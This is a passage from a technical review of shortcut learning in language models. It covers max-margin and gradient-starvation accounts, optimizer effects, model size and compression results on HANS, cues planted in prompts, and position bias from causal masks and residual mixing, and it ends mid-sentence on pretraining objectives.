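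Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the robust feature under three conditions: counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough random inputs relative to the number of counterexamples, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. Without random inputs, as in the two-feature model, memorization is impossible and the solution depends more on the robust feature. Text contains many incidental details that a model can memorize, so the case with random inputs is probably closer to language, but the proof covers only linear models.

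They present this as an alternative to simplicity bias, which they say explains what a network learns early but not why it fails to learn a better feature later. Both of their features are linear and therefore equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition, but the shortcut's scale makes it more available. The result therefore also explains how an early advantage in availability can become permanent.

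If large margins cause the problem, limiting them should help. Puli and colleagues tested four losses, including spectral decoupling, that penalize overly large margins and so push all examples towards similar margins. In the linear example, when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, only the robust feature can give every example exactly the same margin.

### Evidence from text and language models

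The same losses helped on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to 67.8–69.9% with the four losses. The training data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the objective affects how much a text classifier relies on a shortcut, although each score averages only two runs. The results don't show whether large margins or starvation caused the original problem, because spectral decoupling, which came from the starvation account, performed about as well as the other three losses.

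Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied the order of learning more directly. They made two versions of questions from SQuAD. In the harder version of a "who" question, the passage names several people, and the reader must recognize a paraphrase to choose between them. The shortcut version leaves out the sentences about the other people, so the only person named is the answer. A second dataset used word overlap as the shortcut.

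They first trained BERT separately on each version of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. It reached an F1 score of 90% on the shortcut questions after 250 steps and on the harder ones after 350. When they blocked part of BERT's last hidden layer, BERT needed 96 of the layer's units to score 91% on the shortcut questions and 384 to do so on the harder ones. The shortcut was therefore more available to BERT by two measures that don't depend on how common it is in the data.

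Lai and colleagues then mixed the two versions in training. At first, both BERT and BiDAF, an older reading comprehension network, improved much faster on the shortcut questions than on the harder ones. When 90% of the training questions had a shortcut, BiDAF soon scored about 85% on those, but its score on the harder ones barely changed over the next 800 steps. When only 10% had a shortcut, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24.

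BiDAF's final score on the harder questions was 69% after training without shortcut questions and 55% after training on data that was 90% shortcut questions. Lai and colleagues suggest that the few questions left unsolved don't push the model to learn paraphrasing. But the training set stayed the same size, so the number of harder questions fell from 6,306 to about 630, and that alone could lower the score. Training on only those 630 questions would show how much of the drop comes from the shortcut questions.

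Larger language models also learn simple tasks before complex ones. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across models. They learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late, and they usually learned individual skills before tasks that combined two of them. This supports the claim about order but not the claim about starvation, because learning an easy skill may help a model learn a harder one instead of holding it back.

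Two other papers from 2026 apply the idea to finetuning, but neither adds much evidence. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10. It scored 68.8 for accuracy but 19.4 for robustness. However, 70% of the training labels followed the shortcut rule, even where it was wrong. The shortcut therefore predicted the training labels better than the correct rule did, so training would favor it whether or not it was easier to learn.

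Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that common, easy tokens use up most of the training signal before a model learns the rare tokens that matter for reasoning. They don't measure this effect. They also assume that easy tokens produce larger gradients on average, which can't hold for long, because a token's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict it. A large number of easy tokens could still outweigh the rest in total. (Teacher forcing can remove the training signal in another way, which a later section covers.)

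### Effects of the optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and its settings can matter a great deal. On the celebrity photographs, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed worst-group accuracy under ordinary training by more than 20 points. The best combination, a high learning rate with strong weight decay, reached 72.8%, so the 40% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported partly reflects their settings. In that best run, the loss was similar on examples that fitted the shortcut and on counterexamples. Puli and colleagues think these settings kept the margins from growing.

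The optimizer also affects which features a model learns first. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient computed on small random batches. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, splits the update to each weight matrix into directions and gives them all the same strength. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns directions in order of strength, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate. Muon therefore lacks this form of simplicity bias, and earlier researchers expected it to rely less on shortcuts.

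Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that whether SGD or Muon does better when a shortcut is removed depends on the data. They trained an image network on handwritten digits and added to each image one bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. The shape and the pixel both predicted the label perfectly, so changing the pixel's intensity changed only its availability. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the pixel had been faint in training, and a lower one if it had been bright.

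They attribute this to SGD concentrating on whichever feature is stronger. When the pixel is faint, the digit's shape is the stronger feature, so simplicity bias protects the network from the shortcut. When the pixel is bright, the shortcut is stronger, and Muon does better than SGD because it learns both features at once. Simplicity bias therefore leads to a shortcut only if the shortcut is the easier feature. The comparison uses the best point in each training run, which developers could not identify without already knowing about the shortcut.

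Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not, apparently because it had learned the step sizes more separately. This is a toy task, and they did not test large language models. The theory also describes plain SGD, which developers rarely use to train large language models because it is unstable at that scale.

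## Model size, depth and compression

Du and colleagues claim that smaller models depend more on artifacts because they have less capacity. They base this on comparisons of finished models, such as BERT-base with BERT-large, or full models with compressed ones. But a larger model usually has more layers and wider ones, and it may also have had more pretraining. Compression adds its own training procedure. Any of these differences could explain why one model relies on a shortcut more than another.

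### Larger models on HANS

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) finetuned six sizes of BERT and two sizes each of RoBERTa and ALBERT on MNLI. The table gives averages over 3 to 16 runs. A model that relied only on word overlap would score 50% on HANS.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 76.3% | 52.3% |
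| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.5% | 70.5% |

Each large version did better than its base version. But from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rose by almost 13 points while HANS accuracy barely changed, so a model can get much better at the task while still relying on the shortcut.

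The gap between BERT-base and BERT-large also depends on the training code. With different code, BERT-base scored only 54.0% on HANS and BERT-large 72.0%, a gap of 18 points instead of 9. Changing the code shifted BERT-base's score by 15 points, a larger difference than the table shows from tripling its parameters.

ALBERT-base did as well as BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters, about as many as BERT-mini has. It is as deep and as wide as BERT-base but reuses the same weights in all twelve layers. Parameter count alone therefore can't determine how well a model does. But ALBERT was also pretrained differently from BERT, so this comparison doesn't show that depth or width is responsible.

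### Depth, width and pretraining

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied BERT's depth and width separately. They looked at MNLI pairs in which the premise entails a hypothesis containing a negation word. These pairs are counterexamples to the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation, and they made up only 1,483 of the 205,357 training pairs. Adding layers and widening them both reduced errors on these pairs in pretrained models, but size made almost no difference in models that started from random weights.

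The most likely reason is that a larger model learns more from pretraining, which makes robust features easier to use in finetuning. Larger pretrained models also make fewer errors on MNLI overall, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to negation.

Mueller and Linzen (2023) found in *How to Plant Trees in LMs* that depth matters more than width for learning grammatical rules. They finetuned versions of T5, a model that turns one text into another, to rewrite active sentences as passive ones. In every training example the object was the second noun, so "move the second noun to the front" fitted the data as well as "move the object to the front". The test sentences had an extra noun in the subject, as in "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock". A model that learned the shortcut would write that the ravens were applauded. In a second task, turning statements into questions,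 the training data again fitted both a word-order rule and a grammatical one.

The T5 versions all had the same pretraining, on about 34 billion words of web text, and many differed from T5-base in only one dimension. Mueller and Linzen fitted a line to accuracy against parameter count, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the parameters came from extra layers, 0.25 when they came from wider feedforward layers and 0.13 when they came from wider embeddings and hidden states. One wide, shallow version had more parameters than a narrow, deep one but did worse on passives and no better on questions. They suggest that extra layers help because sentences have phrases inside phrases, and a deeper network can combine them step by step.

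Models pretrained on speech addressed to children came to prefer the grammatical rules after about a tenth as much text as those pretrained on web pages or Wikipedia.

The effect of the amount of pretraining text is harder to judge. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that RoBERTa was more robust to changed distributions than BERT-large, which is about the same size but had less pretraining text. However, they also point out that BERT was more robust than the older models, even though it was trained on about 3 billion tokens and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on 840 billion.

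Hendrycks and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy was no smaller in larger BERT and ALBERT models. This doesn't contradict the HANS results, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested natural changes, such as a new genre of text, and a shortcut can still work after such a change. For example, BERT-base finetuned on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both genres in the same way, so the same cues probably worked in both.

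### Compression

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In pruning, they remove weights or attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between words. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of both on BERT-base. DistilBERT and MiniLM are distilled models with six layers. The last two models in the table also have six layers but were not distilled.

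| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| BERT-base with 40% of weights pruned | 65 million | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| BERT-base with 60% of weights pruned | 44 million | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM | 66 million | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer BERT pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% |

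Pruning 40% of the weights lowered the MNLI score by 0.2 points and the HANS score by 5.1. A developer who tested only on MNLI would think the pruning had done no harm. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads had a similar effect.

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that distillation itself makes models less robust, because across three tasks the distilled models had slightly larger relative gaps than the other six-layer models. The HANS results don't support this. All four six-layer models scored within a point of each other and close to the 50% expected from the overlap rule alone, so their smaller size is enough to explain the loss. Results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, give the conclusion a little more support. On one test set with the cues in the claims removed, DistilBERT scored 51.9% and MiniLM 53.4%, compared with 54.7% for the six-layer model pretrained from scratch. But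 BERT's first six layers, with no distillation, scored 52.6%.

The model with 40% of its weights pruned kept all twelve layers and scored about 3 points higher on HANS than the six-layer models, which had almost the same number of parameters. This fits Mueller and Linzen's finding about depth, but the evidence is weak because BERT's HANS scores can vary by several points from run to run.

Lack of capacity doesn't fully explain the losses either, because Du, Mukherjee and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy without making the models any larger. They trained the compressed models on a finetuned BERT-base's predictions, after making those predictions less confident on easy examples:

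sⱼ = pⱼᵈ / Σₖ pₖᵈ

Here pⱼ is the probability that BERT-base gives to label j, and sⱼ is the softened probability. For MNLI, d ranged from 0.5 for the easiest examples to 1 for the hardest. With d = 0.5, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% become about 83%, 8% and 8%. Training MiniLM on the softened probabilities raised its HANS score from 51.4% to 57.8%, compared with 53.7% for unsoftened predictions and 53.8% for softening every example equally. A 66-million-parameter model can therefore rely on the shortcut less than it does after ordinary finetuning.

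### Cues planted in a prompt

Larger models can also pick up a shortcut more readily. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt with four labelled examples and added a cue to every example that had one particular label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They added the same cue to test examples with the other label. Adding the cue only to the prompt or only to the test examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so a large drop when it was in both meant that the model had linked the cue to the label.

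They also tested whether models could extract a film director's name from a text. The cue surrounded the director's name in the prompt but an actor's name in the test. The table shows how many points OPT models of four sizes lost.

| Model | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, sentence | Directors' names, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
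| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts in both classification and extraction. Their results on film reviews support this. However, on product reviews with the sentence cue, performance fell least for the largest model, and on name extraction it mostly fell less for larger OPT models than for smaller ones.

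Where the trend does appear, the reason may be that larger models are better at learning patterns from the prompt, since a pattern can mislead a model only if the model has picked it up. GPT2-base scored 50% on ordinary film reviews, so it hadn't learned the task from the four examples, and the word cue hardly affected it. GPT2-large scored 63%, and the cue lowered its score by 51 points.

The prompts also used the same label for every example with the cue, so the examples fitted both the cue and the intended task. MNLI's training data, by contrast, includes some counterexamples to the overlap rule, and HANS partly measures whether a model has learned from them. A larger model could be better at learning both from these counterexamples and from a cue in a prompt, so the two sets of results are compatible.

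Yuan and colleagues tested prompted models on HANS. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples fell with size, from 75.3% at 7 billion parameters to 48.5% at 13 billion and 3.6% at 70 billion. When the examples included written reasoning and the models reasoned before answering, accuracy rose with size, from 34.9% to 51.1% and 66.2%.

The smallest model's 75.3% is also only about 8 points above chance. Both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment, so a model that guessed at random among the three labels would get 67% of these pairs right. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the same model scored only 40.2%.

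### A shortcut that helped deeper models

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a spurious correlation made deeper models more likely to learn the right rule. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. The sequence 3, 8, 14, 6, 2 is a counterexample because its sum, 33, is odd but its largest number, 14, is even.

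The training set had 16,384 sequences, and the shortcut gave the right answer for 50%, 70% or 90% of them. At 50%, it carries no information about the answer. Each model trained for 15,000 epochs. Chou and Hoang counted a run as a success if the model got all 2,048 test counterexamples right at any check. The table shows the share of 30 random seeds that succeeded.

| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
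|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At 90%, the one-layer, one-head models learned the shortcut and never got more than 3% of the counterexamples right. The two-layer models began the same way, but many later learned to add up the numbers.

Chou and Hoang explain this by saying that the shortcut saturates, meaning that the examples it gets right stop producing much gradient. In gradient starvation, this loss of signal slows the learning of the robust feature. Chou and Hoang propose that in a model with enough capacity, it instead lets the counterexamples reshape the network. The one-layer model lacks the capacity to learn a second rule alongside the shortcut.

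As in the earlier model with two features, once a network relies only on a shortcut with accuracy r, a counterexample produces a larger gradient than an example that fits the shortcut, by a factor of about

r / (1 − r)

which is 9 when r is 0.9. The measured ratio at the end of training was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head models and averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head ones. But this compares equal numbers of each kind of example. In the training set, examples that fit the shortcut are nine times as common, so at a ratio of 9 the two groups pull equally hard overall. Saturation stops the majority from dominating, but it doesn't by itself put the counterexamples in control.

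The attention heads also changed as the explanation predicts. In the two-layer, two-head models at 90%, successful runs ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in unsuccessful runs. This is only a correlation, since Chou and Hoang didn't intervene on the attention or the gradients to test whether success depended on them.

In a version of the task with three labels, the label was the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number was divided by three. Two-layer, two-head models succeeded in 90% of seeds when the shortcut was right half the time and in 93% when it was right 15% of the time, but in none when it was right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. These results are hard to explain by saturation, because a shortcut that is right only half the time can't bring the loss on its examples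 close to zero.

Another possibility is that a model learns part of the right rule by learning the shortcut. To use the largest number's parity, it must learn which numbers are odd, and it needs the same knowledge to work out the parity of the sum. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the two-layer, two-head models had already learned much of the distinction between odd and even numbers by the time they relied most on the largest number. With balanced data, they learned far less of it. If this explanation is right, the benefit may not extend to shortcuts such as word overlap, from which a model learns little about who did what to whom.

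The result also depends on details of the setup. When Chou and Hoang raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% still succeeded at some point, but 15 of them later fell back towards the shortcut. With numbers from 0 to 10, which make the sum easier to learn, models of this kind succeeded in all ten seeds even with balanced data. Extra depth is not always an advantage, even among these tiny models. When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder after division by three, one-layer models reached 50% and no two-layer model exceeded 27%.

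### When capacity helps

Evidence from larger models shows no consistent benefit of size. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted cues. They thought the larger models might be more robust but called the evidence inconclusive. They trained only one model for each combination of size, dataset, method and cue frequency, 162 in total, so they couldn't separate small effects of size from chance.

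*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests whether models assign higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones when the words describing the impossible event are more related to the context. In some model families, the smaller versions did better. For example, BLOOM models with up to 1.7 billion parameters beat those with 3 and 7 billion, and mGPT did better with 1.3 billion parameters than with 13 billion. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, larger OLMo-2 models relied on familiar sentence templates no less than smaller ones did.

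The claim by Du and colleagues holds best for pretrained models finetuned on data with some counterexamples. A larger pretrained model is more likely to have learned useful features, and using them lowers its finetuning loss on the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues say that size helps especially when counterexamples are scarce, but their results on PAWS, where counterexamples were scarcest, are mixed. The larger BERT did better than the smaller one, but the larger RoBERTa did worse.

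## Attention masks, position encodings and reliance on position

A language model may favour the start of a passage because its network gives early words more influence, whatever the training data. It may also do so because the answers in its training data were usually near the start. Only the learned preference is a shortcut. BERT learned this shortcut when Ko and colleagues trained it only on questions answered in the first sentence.

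A built-in preference could still make a shortcut easier to learn. If a network already gives early words more influence, it might learn "the answer is near the start" sooner than "the answer is in the middle", even when the data support both rules equally well. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the early position would be more available.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known position effect in large language models is "lost in the middle". In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with many documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

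The effect is much smaller in recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) ran a similar test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's results varied even less by position when the models reasoned before answering. However, this test was probably easier than the original, because the other documents were random rather than chosen for similarity to the question.

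Some recent models still fail badly on harder tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) put a maths problem among other solved problems in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, and repeating the problem there didn't help, but repetition raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40% to 92%. The models could solve the problems when a copy was at the end of the prompt, so the maths wasn't too hard for them.

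### How information moves between positions

In each layer of a transformer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. A causal mask limits these to the position itself and earlier ones. GPT models use a causal mask because they predict the next word, but BERT doesn't use one.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares repeated attention to mixing paints until they are all one colour. Residual connections slow the mixing by adding each position's existing content to what attention brings in.

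Position encodings give a model information about word order. Sinusoidal encodings add a position signal to each input. ALiBi lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two words. RoPE rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score depends on how far apart the words are.

Three tokens are enough to show the effect of the mask. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the first token contains only itself, the second is half first and half second, and the third is a third of each. In the next layer, the last token averages these three mixtures:

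share of token 1 = ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/18

share of token 2 = ⅓ × (0 + ½ + ⅓) = 5/18

share of token 3 = ⅓ × (0 + 0 + ⅓) = 2/18

The first token gets the most because it also reaches the last token through the second.

If each position instead keeps half of its own content in every layer and takes the other half from attention, the shares after two layers are 23/72 for the first token, 17/72 for the middle token and 32/72 for the last. The middle token has the smallest share because it has fewer routes forward than the first token, and because the last token keeps much of its own content.

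The same calculation for deeper networks shows that this U-shape depends on the amount of mixing. Each cell gives the percentages that the last token draws from tokens one, two and three.

| Layers | Attention only | Half attention | One tenth attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 | 3, 3, 93 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 | 7, 6, 87 |
| 4 | 89, 10, 1 | 56, 24, 20 | 13, 11, 76 |
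| 10 | 99.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 90, 8, 2 | 30, 19, 50 |

With half attention, the U-shape has gone by the fourth layer. With one tenth, it is still there after ten.

### Whether deep networks collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the pattern in the attention-only column is general. Let P_t(i, j) be the share of token i's context that comes from token j at depth t. In a causal network with bounded weights and no residual connections or position encodings,

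P_t(i, 1) → 1 as t → ∞, and P_t(i, j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for j > 1

where C is a constant below 1 and ε is the smallest attention weight that a token can give to one it can see. The first token sees only itself, so it never changes its mixture, while every other token takes at least ε from it in each layer. Attention weights can be tiny but never zero, so the text's content can delay the collapse but not prevent it. Restricting each token to a short window of earlier ones also only slows the collapse.

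Position encodings that favour nearby words have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues found that with a penalty of m per token of distance, as in ALiBi, the most influential token at depth t is about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. Their experiments used m = 0.8, which puts that token about 8 places back at depth 10 and 16 at depth 20. RoPE favours recent words less strongly.

Real language models have dozens of layers and don't collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by including residual connections. They describe layer t as

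R_t = (1 − λ_t)I + λ_t A_t

where A_t contains the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ_t is attention's share of the result. Under similar assumptions to Wu and colleagues', the network collapses if the sum of all the λ_t is infinite and doesn't if the sum is finite. A constant half therefore still leads to collapse, as in the table, but shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do not. Since no real network is infinitely deep, the practical point is that the total amount of mixing matters, and not just the number of layers.

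Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated each layer's λ_t from the relative sizes of the residual and attention contributions, then predicted how much each of 256 tokens influences the next word. They measured the actual influence by how strongly the predicted word's probability responds to small changes in each token's input vector. Their error measure is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one.

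Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with every λ_t fixed at a half, and 0.09 with the estimated λ_t. Including a residual path therefore helps very little unless its strength is right. Making attention stronger or weaker in six models produced changes in the direction the theory predicted in all 24 comparisons.

This is strong evidence about how influence spreads through trained models, but weaker evidence that the pattern is built in, because the λ_t come from trained models and training may have shaped them. For this reason, Chowdhury (2026) calls the argument partly circular in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*.

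### The pattern before training

Chowdhury measured influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The U-shape was already present across 2,048 positions, and removing RoPE barely changed it. Untrained GPT-2 networks also showed the U-shape. Attention is nearly uniform with random weights, so these networks behave much like the three-token example.

For a long text and no residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position x (0 is the start and 1 the end) after H layers:

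ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

In a four-layer model, a token 1% of the way into the text has about 290 times as much influence as one halfway through. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the last token.

Training didn't remove the U-shape. In the pretrained Qwen2, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one, up from about 100 times before training. The trained model had also learned to respond to the boundaries between documents. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) as evidence that position preferences persist when a text's words are scrambled, so they don't seem to depend on meaning.

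Chowdhury also argues that the network learns to use middle positions more slowly, because the gradient from them is weakened in the same proportion as their influence. If so, a network should learn a cue at either end before an equally predictive cue in the middle, which would be simplicity bias applied to position. But Chowdhury didn't compare how quickly networks learn such cues. The 100-step training experiment shows only that the U-shape persists.

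A trained model can be accurate even at positions with low average influence, because it can attend strongly to a word in the middle when the question depends on it. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but Li and colleagues found a gap of only 3.5 points between Qwen3-8B's best and worst document positions in English. The texts and model versions differed, but the comparison suggests that a model can largely compensate for its default bias toward the start and end of a text.

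### What skewed training data add

Wu and colleagues varied the mask, the encodings and the training data in small attention networks. Each prompt listed eight labelled items followed by a query item, which the network had to label. The test items came from new classes, so the network had to find the answer in the prompt. When the answer's position was random during training, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly, whichever encoding they had.

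The researchers then trained two-layer networks on prompts where the answer was always first or last, with equal probability. With a causal mask and no position encodings, the networks learned to favour only the first position. With sinusoidal encodings or RoPE, they learned to favour both ends, with or without the mask. Accuracy was U-shaped across positions only after this training, not when the training answers were spread evenly or always in one place.

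So on the same data, the mask alone let the networks learn a preference for the start but not for the end. This is the most direct evidence that architecture can affect which position shortcut a network learns. However, most language models also have position encodings, and the small networks could learn either preference when they had them. The mask might still favor the start, but final accuracy doesn't show whether the networks learned one preference sooner.

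In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that the U-shape is an adaptation to what a model is trained to retrieve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven words. Training on both tasks together gave GPT-2 a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end of the list.

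The preference for the end comes from the data, since the tasks required the last few words more often. But recalling the whole list requires every word equally, so the data doesn't explain the preference for the start. Salvatore and colleagues attribute that preference partly to processing text in one direction. A recurrent network, which also processes text in order, had the same preference, while T5, whose encoder processes the whole list at once, did not. These networks differ in other ways too, but architecture is still needed to explain the preference for the start.

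Other results confirm that the default doesn't determine a model's behaviour. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through further pretraining on long texts. At first the model was worst at retrieving facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through a text, but this weakness shrank with training. The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading, most models did worst in the middle of the document on word and paragraph tasks, but best there when choosing a missing sentence. The researchers suspect that surface cues helped the models choose the sentence.

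### Early and late answers in trained retrievers

The clearest evidence for a learned position shortcut comes from dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by similarity. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, generated queries that only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article could answer. They finetuned eight pretrained models on each kind of query and on an even mixture, with about 41,000 examples each time.

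All eight models learned to favour the part of the document that had contained the answers in training. On early answers, Qwen3-0.6B had a ranking score (from 0 to 1) of 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On late answers, it scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. The preference also raised scores when the test data had the same skew. On FEVER, where the evidence is mostly near the start, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, while those trained on the even mixture averaged 0.357.

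The data therefore determined the direction of the preference, but the architecture may have affected its strength. Yu and colleagues measure sensitivity to position as one minus the ratio of a model's worst score to its best. The table shows averages of their results on short passages, calculated separately for the four models with a causal mask and the four without.

| Models | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Even mixture |
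|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a causal mask | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Without a causal mask | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Models with the mask became more sensitive after training on beginnings than on ends, and models without it did not. We would expect this if the mask makes a preference for the start easier to learn. But the two groups also differ in pretraining and in how they reduce a document to one vector, and results vary within each group. Qwen3-0.6B has the mask but was slightly more sensitive after training on ends, and BERT accounts for most of the difference between beginnings and ends in the group without it. The models with the mask also leaned towards the end before finetuning, so the shortcut they learned most strongly didn't match their initial preference.

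### Separating a default from a learned shortcut

To show that the mask causes shortcut learning, an experiment would have to subtract the default. Let G be the gap in accuracy between answers at the start and answers elsewhere. The effect of the mask on learning is

[G(mask, skewed data) − G(mask, balanced data)] − [G(no mask, skewed data) − G(no mask, balanced data)]

Suppose that skewed data raise the gap from 5 points to 25 in a network with the mask and from 0 to 20 in one without it. The data added 20 points in both networks, so the mask produced only the default gap of 5 points. If the gap with the mask had risen to 35 instead, the mask would have added 10 points to what the network learned from the skew.

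Isolating the mask's effect would require comparing networks that differ only in the mask, with the same size, position encodings and pretraining text, and several training runs of each. It would also help to place equally predictive cues at the start, middle and end of the input, then measure how soon each network relies on each cue and how many counterexamples are needed to undo that reliance. Wu and colleagues varied both the mask and the skew in the training data, but only in tiny networks on an artificial task. Yu and colleagues used real language models, but did not compare pairs that differ only in the mask.

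## Pretraining objectives compared: masked, replaced and next words

A model's pretraining objective usually determines whether it has a causal mask. Du and colleagues claim that the objective is itself a cause of shortcut learning. They suggest that different objectives give models different inductive biases, and cite differences in robustness between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

### Four prediction tasks

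The sentence "The doctor was paid by the actor" shows how the objectives differ. Masked-word prediction hides some words and trains the model to restore them. With "paid" hidden, the model sees "The doctor was ___ by the actor". The loss is

L_masked = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x_M)

where M is the set of hidden positions and x_M is the sentence with blanks in those positions. A model that gives "paid" a probability of 20% has a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 80%, the loss is 0.2.

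BERT also learned next-sentence prediction. It received two passages, A and B, and had to judge whether B followed A in the original text. After the sentence about the doctor, B might be "She put the money in the bank" or an unrelated passage about penguins. If c is the correct answer, yes or no, the loss is

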